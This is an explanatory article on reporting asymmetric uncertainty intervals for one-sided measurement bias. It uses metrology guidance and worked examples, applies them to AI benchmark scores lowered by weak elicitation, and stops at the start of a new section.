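# Asymmetric coverage intervals for one-sided measurement error

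## One-sided measurement error and the intervals used to report it

A one-sided measurement error can push a result in only one direction. Laying a ruler at a slant across a table makes the measured width too large, never too small. An AI model tested with a clumsy prompt or too few attempts tends to score below what it can do. People usually report such results with a margin of error, and the familiar plus-or-minus form extends equally far above and below the result. If the error runs only one way, part of that margin is on the wrong side of the result. An asymmetric coverage interval extends further in the direction where the true value probably lies.

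The rules for stating margins of this kind come from metrology, the science of measurement. Its reference text is the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), which seven international organisations backed in the 1990s. The 2008 edition is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which now maintains the text. In 2017 the committee extended the name GUM to a suite of documents, which JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) introduces. Below, GUM means only the 1995 guide with its 2008 corrections.

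### The basic terms

A measurement of a quantity with true value θ gives a reading, x. (The GUM prefers "value of the measurand", where the measurand is the quantity being measured, but JCGM treats the two phrases as equivalent.) The difference between x and θ traditionally has two parts. Random error varies unpredictably between repetitions, has an expected value of zero, and usually shrinks as observations accumulate. Systematic error, or bias, stays the same across repetitions of the same procedure.

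The bias of interest here is a shortfall, B, which is never negative:

x = θ − B + random error

Only B is one-sided, so a single reading can still land above the true value if the random error is positive and larger than the shortfall. B lowers the readings on average, and collecting more of them under the same conditions does not reduce this effect.

The error in a reading is a fixed but unknown number, while uncertainty describes how widely the plausible values of θ spread, given what the measurer knows. The standard uncertainty, u, expresses that spread as a standard deviation. For the average of n independent observations, each with standard deviation s, u = s/√n.

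JCGM allows a component of uncertainty to be evaluated without repeated observations. This "Type B" evaluation starts from an assumed probability distribution, which expresses a degree of belief based on experience, specifications or general knowledge. The resulting standard deviation is then used in the calculation in the same way as one computed from data. Only a Type B evaluation can give a shortfall a distribution, because repeating the biased procedure never shows how large B is.

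The usual way to turn a standard uncertainty into an interval is to multiply it by a coverage factor and report the estimate plus or minus the product. For a normal distribution, a factor of 1.96 gives 95 percent coverage. The result is a coverage interval, which contains the true value with a stated probability, given the assumed distributions. Because this interval is symmetric about the estimate, it suits a normal distribution much better than an asymmetric one.

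The committee wrote Supplement 1 for lopsided cases. It has the same main title as its parent document, and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) reissued it as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). The user passes whole distributions through the calculation by random sampling (the Monte Carlo method), rather than just a mean and a standard deviation, and reads an interval off the result. The supplement lists "marked asymmetry" in the outcome as one reason to do this, because the ordinary method might then give unrealistic intervals.

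When the distribution is asymmetric, "the 95 percent interval" is ambiguous. The equal-tailed interval leaves 2.5 percent of the probability outside each end. Supplement 1 calls it probabilistically symmetric, which is confusing because its ends may be at quite different distances from the estimate. The shortest interval is the narrowest one that contains 95 percent of the probability. In one reporting example in Supplement 1, the estimate is 1.024 volts, the standard uncertainty is 0.028 volts, and the shortest 95 percent interval is 0.983 to 1.088 volts. That interval extends 0.041 volts below the estimate and 0.064 volts above it. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard uncertainties would have given 0.969 to 1.079 volts, which extends too far below the estimate and not far enough above it.

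### Tilted axes and overshot titrations

The GUM deals with one-sided errors in clause F.2.4.4, "Asymmetric distributions of possible values", through two physical examples.

The first is the cosine error. A technician measures the height h of a column of liquid in a manometer, a pressure gauge, with a device whose axis should be vertical but leans by a small angle β. The device gives a length l = h/cos β. A cosine never exceeds one, so l is never smaller than h. The relation can also be reversed, with l = h′ cos β, so that the observed length never exceeds the quantity h′ that the technician wants. The error then has the same sign as the shortfall B.

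To estimate the likely size of the error, JCGM introduces δ = 1 − cos β, so that the height is l(1 − δ) in the first case and approximately l(1 + δ) in the second. It assumes that the angle β is normally distributed about zero with standard deviation σ, in radians. Although β is equally likely to be positive or negative, δ is about β²/2 for small angles and cannot be negative, so the error is one-sided. If the axis can lean only within one plane, δ has mean σ²/2 and variance σ⁴/2. If it can lean in any direction, the mean is σ² and the variance σ⁴. In both cases the most probable value of δ is zero.

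Suppose the angle varies within one plane with a standard deviation of two degrees, about 0.035 radians, and the device reads 1,000 millimetres. The error then has a mean of 0.61 millimetres and a standard deviation of 0.86 millimetres. A symmetric distribution confined to non-negative values cannot have a standard deviation larger than its mean, so the distribution of this error must be very lopsided. An interval of 0.61 ± 1.69 millimetres would extend down to −1.08 millimetres, although negative errors are geometrically impossible.

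The second example is a titration. A chemist adds reagent to a solution until a signal shows that the reaction has reached its end point, and works out a concentration from the amount added. That amount is always more than the signal needed, never less. The procedure in the GUM is to assume a suitable probability distribution for the excess, then to use its mean and variance in the data reduction. JCGM names two candidates:

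- A uniform distribution from 0 to C, in which every excess up to the limit C is equally probable. Its mean is C/2 and its variance C²/12.
- A half-normal distribution, which is the positive half of a normal curve centred on zero, scaled up so that its total probability is one. Its mean is σ√(2/π) and its variance σ²(1 − 2/π).

In the half-normal distribution, σ is the standard deviation of the full zero-centred normal curve, which is larger than the standard deviation of the half-normal itself. Cutting the curve in half leaves the average squared value at σ², and subtracting the square of the mean, 2σ²/π, gives a variance of σ²(1 − 2/π). The half-normal therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.60σ and a mean of about 0.80σ.

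The uniform distribution suits someone who is sure of the maximum error but has no view about which errors below it are more likely. The half-normal suits someone who thinks small errors are more likely than large ones and cannot name a maximum.

Clause F.2.4.4 is about asymmetric distributions, but both of its examples end with a mean and a variance rather than an asymmetric interval. The mean is not the only sensible summary of such distributions. In *Motivation for AMENDMENT 1 to JCGM 100:2008 (GUM:1995 with minor corrections)*, Bich (2025) notes that the mean may be far from the most probable value, with the median somewhere between, and that the most probable value might be closer to the truth. Bich, who convenes the committee's working group on the GUM, still defends the mean and standard deviation because they are comparatively easy to use in later calculations. The amendment concerns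 nonlinear measurement models, and its draft text, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), changes two other passages but not F.2.4.4. DIN, the German standards body, lists the amendment as *Uncertainty of measurement*, dated July 2026.

### The same structure in an AI test score

Evaluators who test an AI model choose the elicitation, which consists of the prompts, the tools, the budget of attempts or computing time, and whether to fine-tune the model for the task. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, argues that a capability claim that omits these choices describes only a testing configuration. If θ is the score under full elicitation, poor choices lower the measured score below θ, and adding more questions does not correct this. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing for a theory of capability behind AI tests, gives a similar equation in which observed performance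 equals ability, plus systematic shifts that depend on such things as sampling settings and conversational context, plus random error. Those shifts can be positive or negative, so the one-sided model x = θ − B + random error requires the further assumption that weak elicitation can hide ability but cannot create it. This assumption is plausible for a bad prompt, but much less so for benchmark problems in general. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists reasons why scores can be too high as well as too low. For example, always-guess strategies raise scores on multiple-choice medical questions but harm clinical decisions. How well the one-sided model fits actual AI scores is an empirical question for later. Metrologists have only begun to look at AI. The GUM working group held a workshop in November 2025 to understand how it could contribute, according to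 the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026).

### A running example: 50 percent against a threshold of 60

Suppose a model answers half of about 278 questions correctly, so the reading is x = 50 percent. Each question counts as 0 or 100, so individual results have a standard deviation of about 50 points, and the standard error is u = 50/√278 = 3.0 points. A decision, perhaps about extra safeguards, depends on whether the true value θ is above 60 percent.

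Random error alone gives a 95 percent interval of 50 ± 5.9, or 44.1 to 55.9. The threshold is more than three standard uncertainties above the reading, so the case would be easy if there were no other error. Quadrupling the number of questions would halve u and make the case look easier still. But the evaluators also suspect under-elicitation, and they describe the shortfall with one of the two distributions from the titration example, either a half-normal with σ = 6 points or a uniform from 0 to 12 points.

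| Shortfall B, in percentage points | Half-normal, σ = 6 | Uniform, 0 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.79 | 6 |
| Standard deviation | 3.62 | 3.46 |
| Median | 4.05 | 6 |
| Most probable value | 0 | none; all equally probable |
| Largest possible value | no limit | 12 |
| Probability that B exceeds 10 | 9.6% | 16.7% |

The standard deviations are close, and both are larger than the 3 points of random uncertainty, so the shortfall is a bigger problem than random error in this example. The distributions differ more in shape. The half-normal gives more probability to the smallest shortfalls, but it also gives a probability of 4.6 percent to values beyond 12, which the uniform excludes. The last row of the table matters most for the threshold, because a shortfall above 10 points would by itself put the true value above 60 when the reading is 50, and neither distribution makes such a shortfall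 very unlikely.

The values σ = 6 and σ = 12 are illustrative and do not come from any study of AI models. All 95 percent plus-or-minus intervals use the factor 1.96. The calculation of u assumes that the questions are independent, which would be false for a benchmark with clusters of related questions.

Adding the shortfall to the reading is also a simplification, because a percentage score cannot exceed 100. For a reading of 95, the uniform distribution would allow true values up to 107, even before random error is included. For a reading of 50, the largest value is 62, so the cap at 100 causes no problem here. A benchmark with scores near 100 would need a different model of the shortfall, perhaps one in which the shortfall shrinks as the score approaches the cap.

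### Four ways to report the result

An evaluator who believes there is a shortfall can handle this reading in four ways. The first is to correct it by adding the expected shortfall to 50, then put a symmetric interval around the new estimate that includes the uncertainty of the correction. The second is symmetric widening, which keeps the estimate at 50 and extends the interval equally on both sides until it allows for the bias. The third is to propagate the shortfall's whole distribution and report an asymmetric interval that reaches further above the reading than below it. The fourth is to assign the shortfall no distribution and state only the bounds within which it must lie and what they imply for θ.

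## Symmetric intervals: correcting the reading or widening around it

JCGM's GUM asks measurers to correct for any recognised systematic effect that is significant relative to the accuracy the job requires. They should estimate the size of the effect and adjust the result so that the remaining error from it has an expected value of zero. The adjustment is itself uncertain, so its variance goes into the combined standard uncertainty with the other components. The GUM advises against widening the interval instead, except "in very special circumstances", and warns against confusing an uncertainty with a safety limit.

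### Adding the expected shortfall

With the half-normal shortfall of the running example (σ = 6 points), the calculation takes three lines:

- Estimate: 50 + 4.79 = 54.8
- Combined standard uncertainty: √(3.0² + 3.62²) = 4.70
- 95 percent interval: 54.8 ± 1.96 × 4.70 = 54.8 ± 9.2, or 45.6 to 64.0

JCGM lets a measurer skip a correction that is insignificant compared with the combined standard uncertainty. That exemption does not apply here because the correction is slightly larger than that uncertainty. When a quantity's bounds are unequally far from the estimate, JCGM suggests moving the estimate to the midpoint of the bounds. The uniform shortfall from 0 to 12 is an extreme case because the reading is at one end of the range. Moving the estimate to the midpoint gives 56 ± 9.0, or 47.0 to 65.0.

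Why add the mean, and not the median or the most probable value? Krystek (2010), in *Bayesian theory of systematic measurement deviations*, supplies the argument. Krystek, of Germany's national metrology institute, complains that the GUM recommends correction but gives almost no detail on how to do it. The paper starts from a criterion due to Gauss, that the best estimate is the value around which the distribution is most concentrated. For any candidate value ξ, the expected squared distance from the true value splits into two parts:

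E(θ − ξ)² = Var(θ) + (E(θ) − ξ)²

The first part does not depend on ξ. The second is zero only when ξ equals the expected value of θ, which is the reading plus the expected shortfall. Any other choice, including the uncorrected reading, gives a larger expected squared distance. This argument depends on the squared-error criterion, and someone who cared about absolute distance would report the median of θ instead. But the GUM already uses that criterion, because the standard uncertainty is a standard deviation.

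To find the expected shortfall, Krystek writes an equation for the deviation in terms of other quantities, assigns distributions to those quantities, and integrates. The cosine error suits this method well. Suppose a measuring device can lean by up to φ radians either way, with every angle in that range equally probable. For small angles, the expected error is φ²/6 of the length, with a standard uncertainty of φ²/(3√5) of the length. A limit of two degrees and a reading of 1,000 millimetres give a correction of 0.20 millimetres with a standard uncertainty of 0.18 millimetres. These formulas agree with the GUM's for a uniformly distributed angle. The technician needs only a limit on the angle, not an opinion about the size of the error, because geometry relates the two. An evaluator who suspects that a clumsy prompt has lowered a model's score usually has no such equation.

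### When only the mean is known

Sometimes a measurer has only an estimate of a non-negative quantity. A mean alone does not determine a variance, so the uncertainty of the correction is undetermined. Krystek derives it using the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes introduced. Entropy, −∫ p log p, measures how spread out and uninformative a distribution p is. Choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the known facts avoids assuming anything further.

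If the only known facts are a lower and an upper limit, the principle gives the uniform distribution. If they are that B cannot be negative and that its mean is m, maximising the entropy leads to a density of the form C exp(−λB) for B ≥ 0. The total probability must be one, so C = λ. The mean must be m, so λ = 1/m. The result is the exponential distribution:

p(B) = (1/m) exp(−B/m)

An exponential distribution with mean m has a mean square of 2m², so its variance is m² and its standard uncertainty is m. Supplement 1 (JCGM, 2008) assigns this distribution to a non-negative quantity when a best estimate is the only information available.

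An evaluator who knew only that the mean shortfall was 4.79 points would therefore take 4.79 as its standard uncertainty, compared with 3.62 for the half-normal. The corrected interval becomes 54.8 ± 11.1, or 43.7 to 65.9. The same principle gives the half-normal when the evaluator knows the mean square of the shortfall instead of its mean. The interval is therefore four points longer (two at each end) because the evaluator knows a different fact about B, and its centre is unchanged.

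The formula is useful to someone who already has a mean, but it doesn't provide one. If m is set to 4.79 because that seemed about right, the centre of the interval is a guess, even though the formula has a respectable derivation.

### How much the symmetry costs after a correction

The corrected interval is symmetric even though the distribution of θ is lopsided. JCGM defends this as usually convenient, because when the asymmetry is small, a symmetric interval loses about as much probability on one side as it gains on the other.

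In the running example, the symmetric interval's total coverage is surprisingly close to 95 percent. Under the half-normal assumption, 3.7 percent of the probability lies above 64.0 and 1.2 percent below 45.6, so the interval contains 95.1 percent even though neither tail is close to 2.5 percent. The usual justification for the factor 1.96 is the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many comparable errors is approximately normal. That justification is weak here because the shortfall contributes 59 percent of the variance and is far from normal.

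If the shortfall is uniform, the distribution is asymmetric only relative to the uncorrected reading, so correcting the reading removes the asymmetry entirely. A uniform distribution is symmetric about its midpoint and remains symmetric when normal noise is added. The interval 56 ± 9.0 leaves 2.1 percent of the probability beyond each end.

### Why people leave the reading alone

The recommendation to correct the reading is clear and the numbers are good, but Font Avila (2026), in *Using corrections to compensate systematic errors in measuring instruments*, describes the question as a subject of ongoing debate in metrology. Most of the reasons for not correcting are practical.

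Some instruments do not let the user correct the reading. *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias* (Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry, 1997) describes a user who knows that an automated instrument drifts with temperature but is locked out of the software that records the results. The user can change only the acceptance limits. Correcting each value by hand takes time and introduces mistakes, especially at factory speed. The paper's other example is a manufacturer whose position indicators all read about 0.5 percent too high, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percent between units. The customer's specification allows an error of 1 percent, so adjusting the production line would cost money without benefiting the customer.

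Font Avila adds that a laboratory that must correct every reading needs a known correction at every value where it will use the instrument, and some laboratories end up seeking accreditation only for the values at which their standards were calibrated. Correcting may also barely reduce the uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples, a technician calibrates a coarse dial thermometer at 100 °C against a far better standard. Applying the standard's own correction of 0.021 °C gives an expanded uncertainty (the plus-or-minus figure) of 0.58 °C. Ignoring the correction and allowing for the largest error the standard may have gives 0.59 °C. The figures are close because most of the uncertainty in both comes from the technician's reading of the dial.

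Eurachem's *Treatment of an observed bias*, a 2017 leaflet from a network of analytical chemistry organisations, distinguishes cases where rules require, forbid or merely allow correction. Where correction is merely allowed, Eurachem recommends it only if the laboratory can determine the bias reliably and the same correction suits every sample within the method's scope. An unreliable correction may increase the uncertainty. *Treatment of uncorrected bias*, part of a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that scientific laboratories may have documented a bias without understanding its mechanism or being able to reproduce it. In such cases, NIST advises reporting the measurement as taken and adjusting the uncertainty.

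Only this last group of reasons applies to AI tests. An evaluator can add 4.8 to a score in a spreadsheet, but might reasonably want to keep the count of correct answers separate from the correction. Anybody with the questions and the transcripts can check a score of 50 percent, whereas 54.8 includes a judgement about prompts that nobody wrote. The thermometer argument does not apply, because here the choice between correcting the score and widening the interval makes a real difference to the interval's size.

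### Formulas for widening

Krystek gets the uncertainty of an uncorrected reading from the same identity that justified the correction. Setting ξ equal to the reading x makes the second term the square of the expected shortfall, so the uncertainty to attach to x is

u(x) = √(u² + Var(B) + E(B)²)

In the example, the standard uncertainty is √(9.0 + 13.1 + 22.9) = √45 = 6.71. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a half-width of 13.1, so the interval is 50 ± 13.1, or 36.9 to 63.1. Unless the expected shortfall is zero, this uncertainty is larger than that of the corrected result. Krystek regards the increase as the proper penalty for ignoring something one knows.

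A cruder rule adds the bias to the plus-or-minus figure, replacing U with U + b. With U = 9.2, as in the corrected interval, and b equal to the expected shortfall, this gives 50 ± 14.0, or 36.0 to 64.0. The upper end always matches that of the corrected interval because both equal the reading plus b plus U. The U + b interval therefore always contains the corrected interval, so its coverage probability is never lower.

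JCGM discusses the linear form for calibration curves, where the correction and the uncertainty both vary along the curve and the user wants one figure for all of it. People then add the largest correction to the largest uncertainty. JCGM concedes that calculating a correction for every point may be unacceptably expensive, and proposes instead to average the correction over the range, apply that average everywhere, and add the variance of the individual corrections around it to the uncertainty. The user still has a single correction and a single uncertainty, and the estimates are no longer all off in the same direction.

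A third formula puts the squared bias outside the coverage factor, as √(U² + b²). It looks like an ordinary combination of uncertainties and gives a temptingly short interval, 50 ± 10.4. Phillips and colleagues criticise it for seriously understating the uncertainty. They also find Krystek's form, which others had proposed earlier, wider than necessary for a known bias. (Their own proposal is an asymmetric interval.) Both criticisms concern a bias of known size. With the half-normal shortfall, the four intervals compare as follows:

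| Method | Interval | Length | Probability below | Probability above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the reading | 45.6 to 64.0 | 18.4 | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Widen, squared bias inside the factor | 36.9 to 63.1 | 26.3 | under 0.001% | 5.0% |
| Widen, bias added linearly | 36.0 to 64.0 | 28.0 | under 0.001% | 3.7% |
| Widen, squared bias outside the factor | 39.6 to 60.4 | 20.8 | 0.003% | 12.2% |

The interval in the last row contains under 88 percent, which confirms the complaint about the third formula. The 5.0 in the second row needs explaining.

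### Why 50 ± 13.1 contains exactly 95 percent

Krystek's derivation gives a root-mean-square distance, which does not by itself guarantee a 95 percent interval. Multiplying that distance by 1.96 is justified for a normal distribution centred on the reading, but the distribution here is not of that kind. If the shortfall is half-normal, the interval still has 95 percent coverage, for any values of u and σ.

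The true value differs from the reading by D = θ − x = B + E, where E is normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation u, independent of B. (E is the random error with its sign reversed, which leaves its distribution unchanged because that distribution is symmetric about zero.) B is half-normal, meaning that B = |W|, where W is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

If W is positive, D is W + E. If W is negative, D is −W + E, which has the same absolute value as W − E. Because E is symmetric about zero, W − E has the same distribution as W + E. So in both cases the absolute value of D has the same distribution as the absolute value of W + E, and W + E is normal with mean zero and variance u² + σ².

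It follows that D²/(u² + σ²) has the distribution of a squared standard normal variable, chi-squared with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84, the square of 1.96, with a probability of 5 percent. Krystek's formula gives the same variance, u² + σ², because Var(B) + E(B)² is the mean square of B, which for a half-normal is σ². Here u² + σ² = 9 + 36 = 45, and 1.96 × √45 = 13.1.

Statisticians know this as a property of the skew-normal distribution, whose density is 2φ(z)Φ(λz), where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative probability and λ controls the skewness. A lemma in *The universal profile of the invariant factors of (ℤ/nℤ)×* (2025), a number theory paper, states that the sum of a normal variable and a half-normal one is skew-normal with scale √(u² + σ²) and λ = σ/u, which is 2 in the example. Azzalini and Capitanio (1999), in *Statistical applications of the multivariate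 skew-normal distribution*, call it an appealing feature of the one-dimensional case that the square is chi-squared whatever the value of λ. This holds because Φ(λz) and Φ(−λz) add up to one, so the densities at z and −z add up to 2φ(z), as they would for a normal distribution. Skewness moves probability from one side to the other without changing the total at any given distance. In the limit of no random error, λ goes to infinity and the density becomes half-normal, as *A Generalization of the Skew-Normal Distribution* (2011) notes. The excluded 5 percent is then all on one side.

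Practically all of the 5 percent chance that the true value lies outside the interval is above 63.1. For the true value to be below 36.9, the random error alone would have to exceed 13.1 points, more than four times its standard deviation, with almost no shortfall to offset it. The probability of that is less than one in a million. A reader who takes "95 percent, symmetric" to mean a 2.5 percent chance of a true value above 63.1 is therefore wrong by a factor of two.

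The folding step in the proof works for any shortfall distribution. A symmetric interval around the reading contains the same probability as if the shortfall had kept its size and taken a random sign. A half-normal shortfall becomes normal when given a random sign, which is why 1.96 is the right factor for it. A uniform shortfall instead becomes uniform from −12 to 12, and adding normal noise does not make it normal. The formula gives √(9 + 12 + 36) = 7.55 and an interval of 50 ± 14.8. This interval contains about 97.6 percent of the probability because the uniform distribution stops at 12. A half-width of 13.5 would have been enough for 95 percent.

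### What each method costs

Correcting the reading depends on a defensible mean for the error. If the evaluators had chosen σ = 3 for the half-normal, the corrected result would be 52.4 ± 6.9, or 45.5 to 59.3. With σ = 9 it would be 57.2 ± 12.2, or 45.0 to 69.3. The larger σ barely changes the lower end but raises the upper end by ten points, from below the threshold of 60 to above it. In a physical measurement, inspecting the angle of the device can often settle the choice of σ, but in an AI test two competent people could still disagree, one choosing 3 and the other 9.

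Krystek's identity partly answers the objection to correcting the reading. Correcting by an amount c reduces the expected squared distance whenever c is positive and less than twice the real mean shortfall, so a correction of 4.8 points is better than none if the real mean shortfall on tests of this kind is more than 2.4. Leaving the reading alone is a correction of zero, which anyone who believes the error is one-sided considers certainly too small. The case for leaving it alone is strong only when the evaluators take seriously the possibility that the elicitation was fine, because if it was fine, the correction introduces an error.

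Widening also requires a mean, since E(B) appears in both Krystek's formula and the linear one. With σ = 3 or σ = 9, the widened interval would end at 58.3 or 68.6, and these endpoints are slightly further apart than those of the corrected intervals. Widening protects the headline figure of 50 from dispute, but leaves the interval just as open to it.

The widened interval has too much of its length below the reading. Half of the interval from 36.9 to 63.1 lies there, although the true value has only a 14.8 percent probability of being below the reading. The stretch from 36.9 to 45.6 is a third of the total length but contains only 1.2 percent of the probability. The true value could be there only if a high random error coincided with a very small shortfall. Widening makes the interval 43 percent longer than correcting does, without extending it any further upwards.

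*About not Correcting for Systematic Effects* (Klauenberg, Wübbeler and Elster, 2019) also shows that Krystek's widened u(x) is a root expected squared loss, not a standard uncertainty, and that users must not use it in further calculations. The paper concludes that such pairs of reading and uncertainty do not belong in calibration certificates. Suppose ten models each score 50, with independent half-normal shortfalls. Treating 6.71 as an ordinary standard uncertainty and dividing by √10 gives an average of 50 ± 4.2, which excludes the expected true average of 54.8. Averaging reduces the random parts, but the expected shortfall is the same in all ten and does not shrink. NIST asks for a method that keeps the uncertainty and the bias available as components of later statements, which in practice means publishing the two numbers separately.

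On these numbers, correcting the reading is the better symmetric method if the mean can be justified. Widening the interval is a tolerable fallback if nobody will use the result in another calculation. JCGM treats symmetric intervals as convenient with one exception, when errors in one direction have worse consequences than errors in the other. For those cases it describes the equal-tailed interval, whose endpoints can't be found from an estimate and a standard uncertainty alone.

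## Asymmetric intervals from Monte Carlo propagation

The simplest asymmetric interval needs no more information than the symmetric ones. Phillips and colleagues, who criticised two of the widening formulas, propose keeping the corrected interval and expressing its ends as distances from the uncorrected reading.

### Shifting the corrected interval back onto the reading

Let b be the expected shortfall and U the half-width of the interval around the corrected result, x + b. The interval runs from x + b − U to x + b + U. A report that keeps x as the main figure can give the same interval as x with an upper arm of U + b and a lower arm of U − b.

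In one of the paper's examples, a machine inspects parts that are 100 millimetres long. A technician measures a reference standard 15 times, and the average comes out 4.0 micrometres below the standard's calibrated length. The individual readings have a standard deviation of 3.0 micrometres, the standard itself has an uncertainty of 1.5, and all other sources together contribute 5.0. The combined standard uncertainty is

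√(5.0² + 3.0²/15 + 1.5²) = 5.3 micrometres

With a coverage factor of 2, U is 10.6. The machine reads 4.0 too short, so the arms are +14.6 and −6.6 micrometres.

That bias happens to be negative, but nothing in the example rules out a positive one. In another example from Phillips and colleagues, the error can go only one way. A factory floor varies between 20 and 30 °C, while lengths are by convention stated at 20 °C. The part expands more than the machine's scale does, so heat can only make the part measure too long. If every temperature in the range is equally probable, the error is uniform from 0 to 13 micrometres. They reduce this distribution to its mean of 6.5 and standard deviation of 3.8, combine the standard deviation with 7.0 from other sources, and get arms of +9.4 and −22.4. The lower arm is longer because the error makes readings too high.

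If b is larger than U, the lower arm is negative, so the whole corrected interval lies above the reading. Phillips and colleagues expect this to confuse people on the factory floor, so they set a negative arm to zero and accept a somewhat wider interval. For example, if b is 12 points, U is 5 and the reading is 50, the corrected interval is 57 to 67. Their rule extends it to 50 to 67, adding 7 points only to avoid a negative arm.

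The interval's arms also don't scale with the coverage factor. In the length example, a factor of 1 gives +9.3 and −1.3, while a factor of 2 gives +14.6 and −6.6, not double the first figures. To recalculate the arms for a different factor, the user needs the standard uncertainty and the bias, so Phillips and colleagues want the uncertainty statement to include both.

For the test score of 50 with a half-normal shortfall (σ = 6), the method gives +14.0 and −4.4, which is again the corrected interval of 45.6 to 64.0. The calculation uses only the shortfall's mean and variance, so the skew of its distribution does not affect the result.

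### Sampling the whole distribution

Supplement 1 keeps the shape. JCGM sets out a procedure that takes the following form for the test score:

1. Write the quantity of interest as a function of the uncertain inputs. Here θ = x + B − E, where x is fixed at 50, B is the shortfall and E is the random error with its original sign.
2. Assign a distribution to each input. E is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 3, and B is half-normal with σ = 6.
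3. Choose the number of draws, M.
4. Draw a value of B and a value of E, calculate θ, and repeat M times. If B comes out as 4.2 and E as 1.1, θ is 53.1.
5. Sort the M values of θ from smallest to largest.
6. Take their mean as the estimate and their standard deviation as the standard uncertainty.
7. Read the interval off the sorted list.

The half-normal is not among the ten distributions that JCGM tabulates for common situations, but the user can easily sample from it by drawing from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ and taking the absolute value. For the uniform shortfall, the user multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by 12.

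JCGM recommends that M, the number of draws, be at least 10,000/(1 − p), where p is the coverage probability. For 95 percent coverage, this means at least 200,000 draws. A million draws often give an interval length correct to one or two significant digits, and for a simple model they took a few seconds on a personal computer in 2008. Users who don't want to choose M in advance can keep drawing until the results stabilize.

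With a million sorted values, the equal-tailed 95 percent interval runs from the 25,000th to the 975,000th. To find the shortest interval, the computer compares the stretch from the 1st value to the 950,001st with the stretch from the 2nd to the 950,002nd, and so on, and keeps the narrowest. This search slightly favours stretches that are short by chance. JCGM tested the search 1,000 times with 100,000 draws each from a uniform distribution, and the "95 percent" intervals contained 94.92 percent on average, which is close enough for nearly any purpose. The position of the shortest interval is less stable than its length, because sliding the interval a little barely changes the length. In the test-score example, the interval's position can differ by about a tenth of a point between two runs of a million draws.

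JCGM treats the problem as deterministic, because the measurement model and the input distributions already fix the distribution of θ. The random draws are a convenient way to calculate that distribution and do not imitate a physical process. Taking a million draws therefore reduces only the numerical error and adds no information about the AI model or the quality of the prompts.

For the linear model θ = x + B − E, Monte Carlo propagation gives a mean of 54.8 and a standard deviation of 4.70, the same as the correction by hand, because means and variances of independent quantities add whatever their distributions. JCGM accepts the ordinary method for the estimate and standard uncertainty of linear models, but warns that the interval may be invalid when one non-normal input dominates the uncertainty, as the half-normal shortfall does here.

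JCGM's working group is rewriting the supplement as part 7 of the new GUM suite. According to the minutes of JCGM's January 2026 meeting, a draft might be ready to circulate in the first half of that year. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) lists the 2008 text on its *GUM* page, alongside the 2026 amendment to the parent guide.

### The exact distribution for a half-normal shortfall

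The half-normal case does not strictly need sampling, since the distribution of θ has a formula. Let D = B − E be the distance of the true value above the reading. For D to equal d, the shortfall must take some value b ≥ 0 and the random error must supply the difference. Adding up over all possible b gives the density

f(d) = ∫₀^∞ (2/σ) φ(b/σ) · (1/u) φ((d − b)/u) db

where φ is the standard normal density. The exponent contains the sum b²/σ² + (d − b)²/u². Completing the square in b turns this sum into

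d²/ω² + (b − m)²/s²

with ω² = u² + σ², m = dσ²/ω² and s = σu/ω. The first term does not depend on b, so it moves outside the integral and becomes a normal density with scale ω. The rest of the integral is the probability that a normal variable with mean m and standard deviation s is positive, which is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal probability. Since m/s equals (σ/u)(d/ω), the result is

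f(d) = (2/ω) φ(d/ω) Φ(λd/ω), with λ = σ/u

This is the skew-normal density from earlier, with ω = 6.71 and λ = 2. It is twice a normal density centred on the reading, multiplied by a factor that suppresses values below the reading. The factor is 0.16 at half a scale unit (3.4 points) below the reading and almost 1 at two scale units above it.

*Robust mixture of experts modeling using the skew t distribution* (2016) credits this construction, which combines a half-normal and an independent normal variable, to 1986 papers by Azzalini and Henze. Statisticians also use it to simulate skew-normal variables, as in *Bayesian nonparametric location-scale-shape mixtures* (2013).

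To get the ends of an interval one needs cumulative probabilities. The lemma by Martin and Simpson (2025), in *The universal profile of the invariant factors of (ℤ/mℤ)×*, supplies them:

P(D ≤ d) = Φ(d/ω) − 2T(d/ω, λ)

T is Owen's function, an integral that statistical software can evaluate. Solving for the points where the cumulative probability is 2.5 and 97.5 percent gives the equal-tailed interval. The table compares this interval with the other candidates and includes the uniform shortfall from 0 to 12.

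| 95 percent interval or limit | Half-normal, σ = 6 | Uniform, 0 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected and symmetric | 45.6 to 64.0 | 47.0 to 65.0 |
| Equal-tailed | 46.6 to 65.0 | 47.3 to 64.7 |
| Shortest | 46.1 to 64.3 | 47.3 to 64.7 |
| One-sided upper limit | 63.1 | 63.5 |

The upper ends for the half-normal can be worked out on a pocket calculator. Far above the reading the suppressing factor is one, so the probability beyond a given distance is simply twice the normal tail. For 2.5 percent beyond the end, the normal tail must be 1.25 percent, which corresponds to 2.24 scale units:

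50 + 2.24 × √(3² + 6²) = 65.0

The one-sided limit, which leaves 5 percent above it, uses the usual factor of 1.96 and equals 63.1. This is also the top of Krystek's widened interval, because practically nothing lies below the bottom of that interval. The shortcut is accurate whenever σ is at least as large as u, but the lower ends need Owen's function or a simulation.

The shortest interval is only 0.2 points shorter than the equal-tailed one here (18.2 against 18.4). It leaves 1.7 percent of the probability below and 3.3 percent above, so a reader who cares about high scores needs to be given the upper-tail probability separately. The equal-tailed interval also stays equal-tailed when the scale changes. After the scores are converted to log-odds, for example, 2.5 percent of the probability still lies beyond each end, whereas the shortest interval for the score does not generally convert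 into the shortest interval for the log-odds.

### Two sources of asymmetry

An interval can look lopsided for two quite different reasons, and the two shortfall distributions separate them.

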